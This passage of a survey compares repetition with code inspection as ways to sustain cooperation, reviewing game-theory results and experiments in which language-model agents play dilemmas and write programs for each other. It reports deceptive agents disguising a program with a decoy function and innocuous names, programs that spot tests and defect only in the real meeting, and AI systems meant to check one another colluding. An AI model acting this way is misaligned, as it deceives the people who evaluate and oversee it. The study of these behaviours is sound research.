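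Suppose a report indicates "defection" 50% of the time if Row cooperates and 51% if she defects. The detectability of defection is then 0.0004. If Row always cooperates and Column cooperates in nine rounds out of ten, the variance of her payoff is 2.25. She could gain 1 per round by defecting, so δ must be at least about 0.999 to deter her. That much patience is necessary but may not be sufficient. Sugaya and Wolitzky also proved a near-converse for signals that everyone sees, which is that players who are patient enough relative to the noise can reach any payoffs that are better for everyone than a base-game equilibrium. *Repeated Games with Many Players* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2026) finds a similar limit for large groups, where cooperation is impossible if the signals carry too little information per player.

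Extreme patience can therefore make up for very noisy evidence about past play. In a single meeting with inspection, nothing can make up for that much noise. If inspection reports a difference for 50% of identical programs and 51% of different ones, it falls short of the required 60%, and the players defect however much they care about the future.

#### A little inspection in a noisy repeated game

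Block and Levine show that a small chance of detecting intentions can replace the delicate strategies that private monitoring otherwise requires. They build on a 1991 result by Drew Fudenberg and Levine, in which players collect evidence over many rounds, punish each other only rarely, and can gain no more than a tiny amount by deviating. This is only an approximate equilibrium, because a player who knows she has been lucky and that the others have good reports about her could still profit slightly by cheating.

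The theorem adds an inspection before play starts. It has three main conditions:

- For each player, somebody must be more likely to see a warning sign if that player deviates from the agreed program than if everyone follows it. The difference can be any fixed number above zero.
- Players must be able to pass messages through their actions without any one other player being able to block them. With two players this condition holds automatically.
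- The target payoffs must be better for everyone than some punishment that the players can impose on all of them at once, and any profitable departure from the target actions must affect somebody's signals. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual defection punishes both players, so if the signals respond to what the players do, the theorem covers essentially all feasible payoffs above 1 each.

If the players are patient enough, they have an equilibrium with payoffs as close as they like to the target, in which anyone who deviates from the agreed program does strictly worse.

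The proof uses several approximate equilibria with similar payoffs, including one for each player in which that player gets somewhat less. If the inspection suggests that Row deviated, the players sometimes switch to the equilibrium that is worse for her. The penalty can be mild because it has to outweigh only a small gain. Suppose Row could gain at most 0.001 per round by deviating, and deviating raises her chance of receiving the penalty by one percentage point. Any penalty above 0.1 per round then deters her. Because the penalty is mild and infrequent, false alarms only slightly reduce honest players' payoffs.

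The first condition is more demanding than it looks, because the chance of detection must not shrink as the game gets longer and the programs more complicated. Block and Levine suggest that a program might compare randomly chosen lines of the other program with its own. If Row changes one line in a thousand, Column's program must check 200 lines to deter her in a single meeting, but only 24 in a ten-round game. If her program is ten times as long and she still changes only one line, Column's program must check about 240 lines in the ten-round game. The number of lines checked has to grow with the length of the program to keep the chance of detection constant.

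#### Inspectors who report to others

In a large group, each player may be able to inspect only a few others. Block and Levine (2016), in *A folk theorem with codes of conduct and communication*, let players publicly announce what they have found before they act. If inspections are perfectly accurate and at least two others inspect each player, a folk theorem holds. With only one inspector, a deviator could answer an accusation by accusing the inspector, and the rest of the group would not know whom to punish. A second inspector lets the group identify the deviator, who then faces two accusations.

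Inspection can also address a weakness of reputation systems by giving witnesses a reason to tell the truth. Block and Levine describe a society in which people live for three periods. They can give a gift when young, receive one in middle age, and report when old on whether a younger person gave a gift. Reporting leaves an old person slightly worse off, and no one can reward or punish her afterward, so a system based only on past conduct gives her no reason to report. But if she already plans in middle age to stay silent, a young person who detects the plan can refuse her the gift. She can therefore benefit from committing to honest reporting.

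### Deviations that no inspection can see

A single value of q does not reflect that a player can choose among many deviations and will look for one that is hard to detect. An inspection that detects 99% of possible changes to a program does not deter Row if she can find a profitable change among the remaining 1%.

Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) analyse the extreme case in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*. They say that a player has *undetectable deviations* if she can always replace her program with another that looks the same to her opponent and takes whatever action she wants. If both players have undetectable deviations and neither chooses a program at random, the only possible outcomes of program equilibria are the base game's pure-strategy equilibria. In the prisoner's dilemma, the only such outcome is mutual defection.

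Suppose the players are in equilibrium and Row's action is not her best response to Column's. She can switch to a program that looks the same but takes the better action. Column's program receives the same information as before, so it acts the same way, and Row gains. This contradicts the assumption that they were in equilibrium.

In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation fails even if only one player can deviate undetected. If Row can defect unseen, she will defect in any equilibrium, and Column can then do better with a program that always defects than with one that cooperates.

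The theorem applies even if inspection reveals a great deal. Column might learn who wrote Row's program, in what language, and nearly everything about how it works, but this does not help him if a cooperative program and a treacherous one can match in everything he sees. Similarly, Sugaya and Wolitzky show that play in a repeated game must stay close to an equilibrium of the base game if deviations are too hard to detect given how patient the players are.

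#### An experiment with eight programs

Duclaux and colleagues also studied partial transparency, using a prisoner's dilemma with T = 3, R = 2, P = 0 and S = −1, and a set of eight programs. One program always cooperates and another always defects. Four simulate how the opponent would treat certain other programs, such as one that always cooperates. The remaining two search for proofs of limited length. One of these two, DupocBot, is the version of FairBot that Critch and colleagues studied. It cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other program will cooperate.

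With full transparency, some equilibria give full cooperation and others give full defection. In another, both players choose their programs at random and both cooperate with probability 11/18. To see which would emerge, Duclaux and colleagues simulated 1,000 populations with random starting mixtures, in which programs that earned more became more common. Every population reached full cooperation. DupocBot survived in all of them, usually alongside programs that a defector could exploit but that do equally well once the defectors have gone.

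The researchers then made the information imperfect. Each program received a probability for each of the eight programs it might be facing, and cooperated if the total probability of those it would cooperate with was above a cut-off called *caution*. Transparency is the fraction of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that this information removes, from 0 to 1. In one version, programs were easy to confuse if they behaved alike, and in the other, they were easy to confuse if their source code was similar. The table shows the lowest transparency at which full cooperation is an equilibrium.

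| Caution | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Similar behaviour confuses** | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.66 | 1 |
| **Similar code confuses** | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.57 | 0.79 | 1 |

The change is abrupt. In the first version, with caution at 0.8, mutual defection is the only equilibrium outcome at a transparency of 0.47. At 0.48, full cooperation is also an equilibrium, and every simulated population reaches it. Below the thresholds, populations end in mutual defection, except in a few narrow ranges where they cycle and both players cooperate in about a fifth of meetings. Duclaux and colleagues are interested in such thresholds because AI systems meant to check one another might collude instead.

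The cut-off rule probably explains much of the abruptness, since a small gain in information can push a probability from just below 0.8 to just above it and reverse a program's decision. The results also depend on the choice of programs. With full transparency, adding two programs, one of which defects specifically against DupocBot, reduced the share of populations that reached full cooperation to 97.5%. The outcomes of two pairings depend on an unsolved problem about how long certain proofs must be. The results above assume that the proofs are too long for the programs to find. If they are short enough, populations still reach full cooperation at high transparency, but at high levels of caution there is no longer a single threshold, because cooperative equilibria also appear at some low levels of transparency and disappear again at higher ones.

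### Is the program shown the program that runs?

In practice, Row could show Column one program and run another. If Column cannot tell, she can deviate undetected, however carefully he reads the program she shows him. The equivalent in a repeated game is a defection that is never recorded. Patience can make up for such gaps in the record, but in a single meeting Column has only one chance to notice the switch.

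*Remote attestation* uses hardware to address this problem. A chip in Row's computer calculates a fingerprint of the program it has loaded and signs the fingerprint with a secret key that the manufacturer installed. Column checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the program he has read. He has to trust the manufacturer, and the signature is no evidence if Row has extracted the key. The fingerprint also covers only what the chip measured. If the program later fetches instructions from elsewhere, Column cannot tell from a correct fingerprint what the program will do.

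A *smart contract* on a public blockchain does not rely on a single chip. Many computers store the same program, run it and check that they agree on the result, so anyone can read the code that runs. But some contracts allow an owner to replace part of the code later, and a contract controls only what the players have placed under its control. For example, Row's contract can pay Column as promised while Row cheats him on a delivery that the blockchain does not record.

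Even a player who is certain which program will run may not understand it. Block and Levine point out that a skilled programmer can write a program that looks the same as another but isn't, much as a fraudster can pass for a successful businessman. Such programs might even recognise one another by hidden marks that less sophisticated programs cannot detect. Block and Levine expect little deception between players of equal skill. The danger is greater when one player is much better at hiding things than the other is at finding them.

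Even when nothing is hidden, Column can have every number in a large neural network and still be unable to work out what it will do. He can check whether two networks are identical, so exact matching remains possible, but this helps only if he knows that the network cooperates with its copy and defects against others. The corresponding problem in a repeated game is a noisy signal of an action, like the shop's fall in sales. Players in a repeated game can collect more signals over many rounds, and Column can similarly run the network many times before the meeting and observe what it does.

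Such tests cover only some of the inputs a program could receive. Duclaux and colleagues note that a player can deviate without being detected on every input outside the test set. Row could submit a program that cooperates in all the situations Column is likely to test and defects in the one that matters. In a repeated game, Column would face the same problem if he could check only some rounds. Random checks can still deter a patient Row, but if she knows in advance which rounds he will check, she can defect in all the others.

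As with nested simulation, tests therefore deter Row only if her program cannot distinguish them from the real meeting. A test may use round numbers, arrive at an unusual time or involve no real money, and a program that detects any such difference can cooperate in every test and still defect in the real meeting.

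## What language-model agents do under these arrangements

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can act under either arrangement, by meeting the same partner repeatedly or by writing programs that read each other's code. Because the models take instructions in plain English, researchers can test the same model under several arrangements and compare the results. A model's successors may not behave the same way, so it matters which models a study used.

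### Six models and four games

Tewolde and colleagues made the first such comparison. They tested six models from 2024 and 2025: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one that reasons before answering and one that does not. The models played four games in which selfish play leaves everyone worse off than cooperation would:

- A prisoner's dilemma with T = 3, R = 2, P = 1 and S = 0.
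- The *traveller's dilemma*, in which two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices match, both get that price. Otherwise the cheaper seller gets the lower price plus 2 and the other gets the lower price minus 2, so each wants to undercut the other slightly.
- A *public goods game*, in which three players each keep one unit or put it into a pool that grows by half and is then split equally.
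- A *trust game*, in which one player decides whether to invest more money with another, who decides at the same time whether to share the proceeds.

The researchers told each model to maximise its own points and gave the actions neutral labels. Each combination of models played three times, and the models made more than 50,000 decisions in all.

Under repetition, the models kept the same partners, saw the last three rounds and knew that another round would follow with probability 0.8. Under reputation, they changed partners every round. One version showed them their partner's recent games, and another also showed what that partner's earlier partners had done before. The other two arrangements were a mediator, which acts for any player that delegates to it, and a contract that ties payments between the players to their actions.

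The table shows average payoffs on a scale from 0 (everyone defects) to 1 (everyone cooperates). "After selection" is the average payoff once better-scoring models have spread, as explained below.

| | Four games | Four games, after selection | Prisoner's dilemma only |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No mechanism** | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| **Repetition** | 0.59 | 0.99 | 0.77 |
| **Reputation, simple record** | 0.32 | – | 0.41 |
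| **Reputation, fuller record** | 0.23 | – | 0.36 |
| **Mediator** | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| **Contract** | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.84 |

With no mechanism, only GPT-4o, the oldest model, cooperated often. In theory, each of the other arrangements can sustain full cooperation, so differences in cooperation between them reflect how the models behaved.

Contracts did best, but they change the payoffs from outside, as a court would, so their success is weak evidence about repetition or transparency. The gap between repetition and the mediator is uncertain because the margins of error on their four-game averages are 0.14 and 0.08, and their scores in the prisoner's dilemma are close. Repetition fell furthest behind in the traveller's dilemma and the public goods game, where GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often defected in the first round.

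Reputation did worst. The models usually defected against partners who had just defected, as they should in theory. But they also cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record at all, so partners gained little from a good record.

### What happens when better-scoring models spread

The averages above assume that all six models are equally common. Tewolde and colleagues also calculated what would happen if users switched to whichever models earned more. They started with equal shares and let each model's share grow or shrink over 1,000 steps according to its payoff against the current mix. Under repetition, the average rose from 0.59 to 0.99.

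Each model's behaviour stays fixed in this calculation, and only the mix of models changes. The even mix scores poorly because many meetings involve models that defect early or choose erratically. Models that cooperate with cooperators and punish defectors lose a little in these meetings but do very well with one another. As they spread, the other models have fewer partners to exploit and fall further behind. In the repeated traveller's dilemma, the average payoff rises from 3.1 to the maximum of 5, while GPT-4o would earn only 2.9 against the final population.

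Without a mechanism, the same process works against cooperation. GPT-4o's cooperative moves benefit only its opponents, so GPT-4o dies out and the average falls from 0.07 to 0.02.

The rise to 0.99 also depends on where the population starts. A reciprocating model would gain nothing by entering a population of models that always defect. Most of the six models already tended to reciprocate, so reciprocating models had others to cooperate with from the start.

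### Why the continuation probability made so little difference

In the prisoner's dilemma, the models' scores did not rise with δ, although theory suggests that cooperation should become easier as δ increases. Under repetition, the score was 0.86 at δ = 0.7, 0.77 at 0.8 and 0.84 at 0.9. Under the simple form of reputation, it fell from 0.54 at δ = 0.7 to 0.32 at 0.9.

The result for repetition is consistent with the folk theorem. With these payoffs, grim trigger sustains cooperation if δ is at least 1/2, and all three values of δ are higher. The three-round memory does not raise the threshold, because two players who defect whenever they can see a defection will keep each other defecting forever.

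Human players, by contrast, cooperate more as δ rises further above the threshold, probably because cooperating becomes less risky. With these payoffs, cooperating at δ = 0.7 is worthwhile only if the partner is at least 43% likely to use grim trigger rather than always defect. At δ = 0.9, 11% is enough. The models may have used a familiar strategy for repeated dilemmas without weighing this risk. A test at δ = 0.3, where defection is the only equilibrium outcome, would show whether their choices depend on δ at all.

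Memory also made little difference under repetition, where the score was about 0.85 with either two or four visible rounds. But that range is narrow, and *The Memory Curse* (2026), which varies the visible history from 0 to 80 rounds with a 99% chance of another round, links longer recall to weaker cooperative intentions.

### How close a mediator comes to code inspection

*CoopEval* had no condition in which the agents could read each other's code. The mediator condition comes closest. Tewolde and colleagues list games in which agents can do so as future work.

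Each model first proposes a plan for what the mediator will do, depending on how many players delegate to it. The models then vote on the proposals, see the winning plan and decide whether to delegate. In the prisoner's dilemma, a good plan is for the mediator to cooperate if both players delegate and defect if only one does.

With payoffs T = 6, R = 5, P = 1 and S = 0, a player who delegates under this plan earns the same as one who submits the exact-match program: 5 if the other player does the same, 1 against a defector and 6 against an unconditional cooperator. In both arrangements, a conditional response takes effect within a single meeting, and the player cannot change it afterwards.

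But the mediator only counts who has delegated. It does not have to work out what an unfamiliar program will do, so it never misses a deviation or raises a false alarm. The vote also leaves the players with a single plan, whereas two exact-match programs fail to cooperate if their authors word them differently. The players do have to trust a third party, though. The experiment shows that many models will use a reliable conditional commitment when someone provides one, but not that they could create one by reading each other's code.

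Some models did poorly even on this easier task. In the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game, mutual delegation was an equilibrium under 80–89% of the proposed plans. A plan fails, for instance, if the mediator cooperates on behalf of a lone delegator, because the other player can then exploit the delegator. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B also did not delegate consistently. GPT-4o sometimes identified delegating as the dominant choice but still randomised, to "stay unpredictable".

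### Language models that write programs for each other to read

In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) let programs written by models read each other's code. They first tested whether models could understand such programs. They took 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma from a public software library and asked models whether each one would cooperate for ten rounds with a player who always cooperates. Kimi-K2, the 2025 model they then used in the games, answered correctly 83% of the time when it reasoned step by step, even after the researchers replaced the names in the code with meaningless strings.

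That accuracy would be enough to sustain cooperation if it carried over to real inspection. With a false-alarm rate of 17%, cooperation under the payoff table above requires a detection probability of about 34%, well below 83%. However, the question was easier than the one an inspector faces. The correct answer was the same for tit-for-tat and for a program that always cooperates, although only tit-for-tat punishes defection. The models may also have seen these strategies in training, and nobody had written the strategies to deceive a reader.

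In the main experiment, two Kimi-K2 agents played ten matches against each other. Before each match, each agent described a strategy in words and then turned it into a Python program. After the first match, the agents also saw the opponent's last program and the results so far before writing new ones. In each match, the programs played ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma with T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. Each program could read the other's current code and all the moves made so far in the match.

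The same agents also played the *Coin Game*, in which two players collect red and blue coins on a small grid. A player gains 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points.

The researchers gave the agents one of three objectives. Some only had to maximise their score. Others had to do so as cooperatively as possible, without deceiving or harming the opponent, though they could defend themselves. A third group could mislead the opponent wherever this helped. The researchers ran each experiment ten times.

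The agents' objectives shaped their programs. According to the researchers' GPT-4o classification, cooperative agents mostly wrote defences against the opponent's last program and sometimes copied parts of it. Deceptive agents tried to exploit weaknesses most often and were the only ones to use feints with any frequency. In the Coin Game, one deceptive agent planned to disguise a program that predicted its opponent's next move by adding a decoy function and a comment calling the program a "slightly improved greedy heuristic". The agent left both out of the final program but still gave its functions innocuous names.

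All three kinds of agent earned most against cooperative opponents. The deceptive agents and those that simply maximised their score both exploited the cooperative agents, but only moderately, and the deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then calculated which kinds would spread if successful agents became more common. In the prisoner's dilemma, populations of cooperative agents and populations of deceptive agents were both stable. In the Coin Game, the score-maximising agents took over from every starting mix.

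#### Why this does not isolate transparency

These agents could have cooperated for several reasons. A program could read its opponent's code and respond to it, but it could also play tit-for-tat within the ten rounds. Its author would also face the same opponent in the next match and could expect retaliation there. The experiment combines inspection with both kinds of repetition and has no control group whose programs could not read each other, so nobody can tell how much of the cooperation was due to transparency.

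There are signs that much of the cooperation came from repetition. The programs used the opponent's code most in the first match and much less afterwards. In the prisoner's dilemma they also became simpler, as the agents settled on variants of tit-for-tat. But the agents still responded to each other's code between matches, since only 9.9% of the programs written after the first match had no clear link to the opponent's previous program. This is closer to using a detailed record of past conduct than to inspecting the opponent's current program, because the opponent may have changed its program since the last match.

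People often cooperate in games of known length without inspection, and language models may do the same. The agents' cooperation therefore doesn't prove that inspection worked, even though they also knew that each match had ten rounds.

A smaller experiment left out the repeated rewriting. Two agents running on DeepSeek-V3, another 2025 model, each wrote one program for a 20-round match, with instructions to cooperate if the other program seemed similar. They wrote separately, so a test for identical code would almost certainly have failed. Over ten runs, the programs cooperated in 85.5% of moves, and in 305 of 306 cases in which both had cooperated in the previous round. But the instructions also suggested cooperating at first and falling back on strategies such as tit-for-tat, so repetition could again explain this result.

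### Newer experiments with forms of transparency

*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) replaces code with strategies written in plain English. One player, the dictator, reads the other's strategy and then either splits a sum of money or takes it all. The players later swap roles. With a sum of 60 and Glass's utility function, the recipient gains about five times as much utility from sharing as the dictator loses, much like cooperation in the payoff table above. Claude Opus 4.6 read each pair of strategies and decided what the dictator's strategy implied.

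Of nine strategies, the most successful was "share if and only if the other would share with me". Eight of the nine shared with it, while five shared with a strategy that always shares and only one shared with a strategy that always takes. The strategies needed no memory of earlier play. When two copies of the winning strategy meet, the rule is consistent with both sharing or both taking, a circularity that text matching avoids. Claude decided that they would share.

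Language models thus seem able to recognise conditional cooperation without identical texts or formal proofs. Glass contrasts this with a 2013 tournament of programs that could read each other's source code. The top three programs there ignored their opponents' code and played randomly. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) likewise uses language models to interpret an opponent's code. But in Glass's own tournament, Claude only applied strategies it was given, so the results do not show what a model would choose for itself. The fixed programs that Duclaux and colleagues studied do not show this either.

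In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) gave nine models, including GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, only a percentage for how similar they were to the other player in a single prisoner's dilemma. Six models always defected at 0% similarity and always cooperated at 100%, with most of the change between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini always defected. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity but stopped cooperating at higher scores.

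A similarity score doesn't let either player respond to the other's choice. Even when the score is 100%, a model can defect without changing what the other does, so only evidential reasoning supports cooperation. The models also relied on the score too easily. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated even when the score supposedly came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls.

When Kundu and colleagues calculated similarity scores from the models' answers to personality or moral questions, the models achieved about 72% of the possible gain from cooperation. They rank this just above the mediator in *CoopEval*, but their figure comes from the prisoner's dilemma alone, while the mediator's is an average over four games. In the prisoner's dilemma, the mediator scored 0.83 and repetition 0.77, both higher than similarity scores, although the two studies did not test the same models.

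Other follow-ups study agreements and institutions. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) let agents negotiate contracts, some of which the system turns into code, and found that the contracts could improve cooperation beyond what ordinary trading achieved. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026) moves the comparison to a simulated marketplace and adds mechanisms such as sanctions and courts. An enforced contract determines what happens after a given action, but it does not show either party how the other makes decisions.

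### An experiment that would compare the two directly

None of these experiments tests repetition and code inspection separately on the same models. A direct comparison would need four conditions: a single meeting without inspection, repetition alone, inspection alone, and both together. The models, payoffs and instructions should otherwise be identical. Models should write programs in all four conditions, because writing a program may itself change how they play. Without inspection, the programs would receive an empty input in place of the opponent's code. Each new program should face a new, anonymous opponent, so that rewriting programs does not reintroduce repetition.

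The experimenters could compare the two conditions fairly because δ and the detection probability q have the same threshold of 1/5 in the payoff table above, provided that inspection raises no false alarms. They could set δ and q to 0.1, then 0.3, then 0.8. They could produce a given q by showing each program the opponent's real code with probability q and a copy of its own code otherwise. If models respond to incentives as the theory assumes, cooperation should be rare at 0.1 in both conditions and possible at 0.3 and 0.8.

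Two further changes should distinguish the two mechanisms. Raising the temptation payoff from 6 to 12 should make cooperation harder under repetition but not under perfect inspection. Announcing the last round should undermine only the cooperation that depends on repetition, and programs that read each other could still cooperate to the end. The researchers should report how often one player exploits the other as well as average payoffs. They should also swap in a program that defects in the last round but has the same record of past moves as the one it replaces. If the other program still cooperates, it was relying on the record rather than the code.
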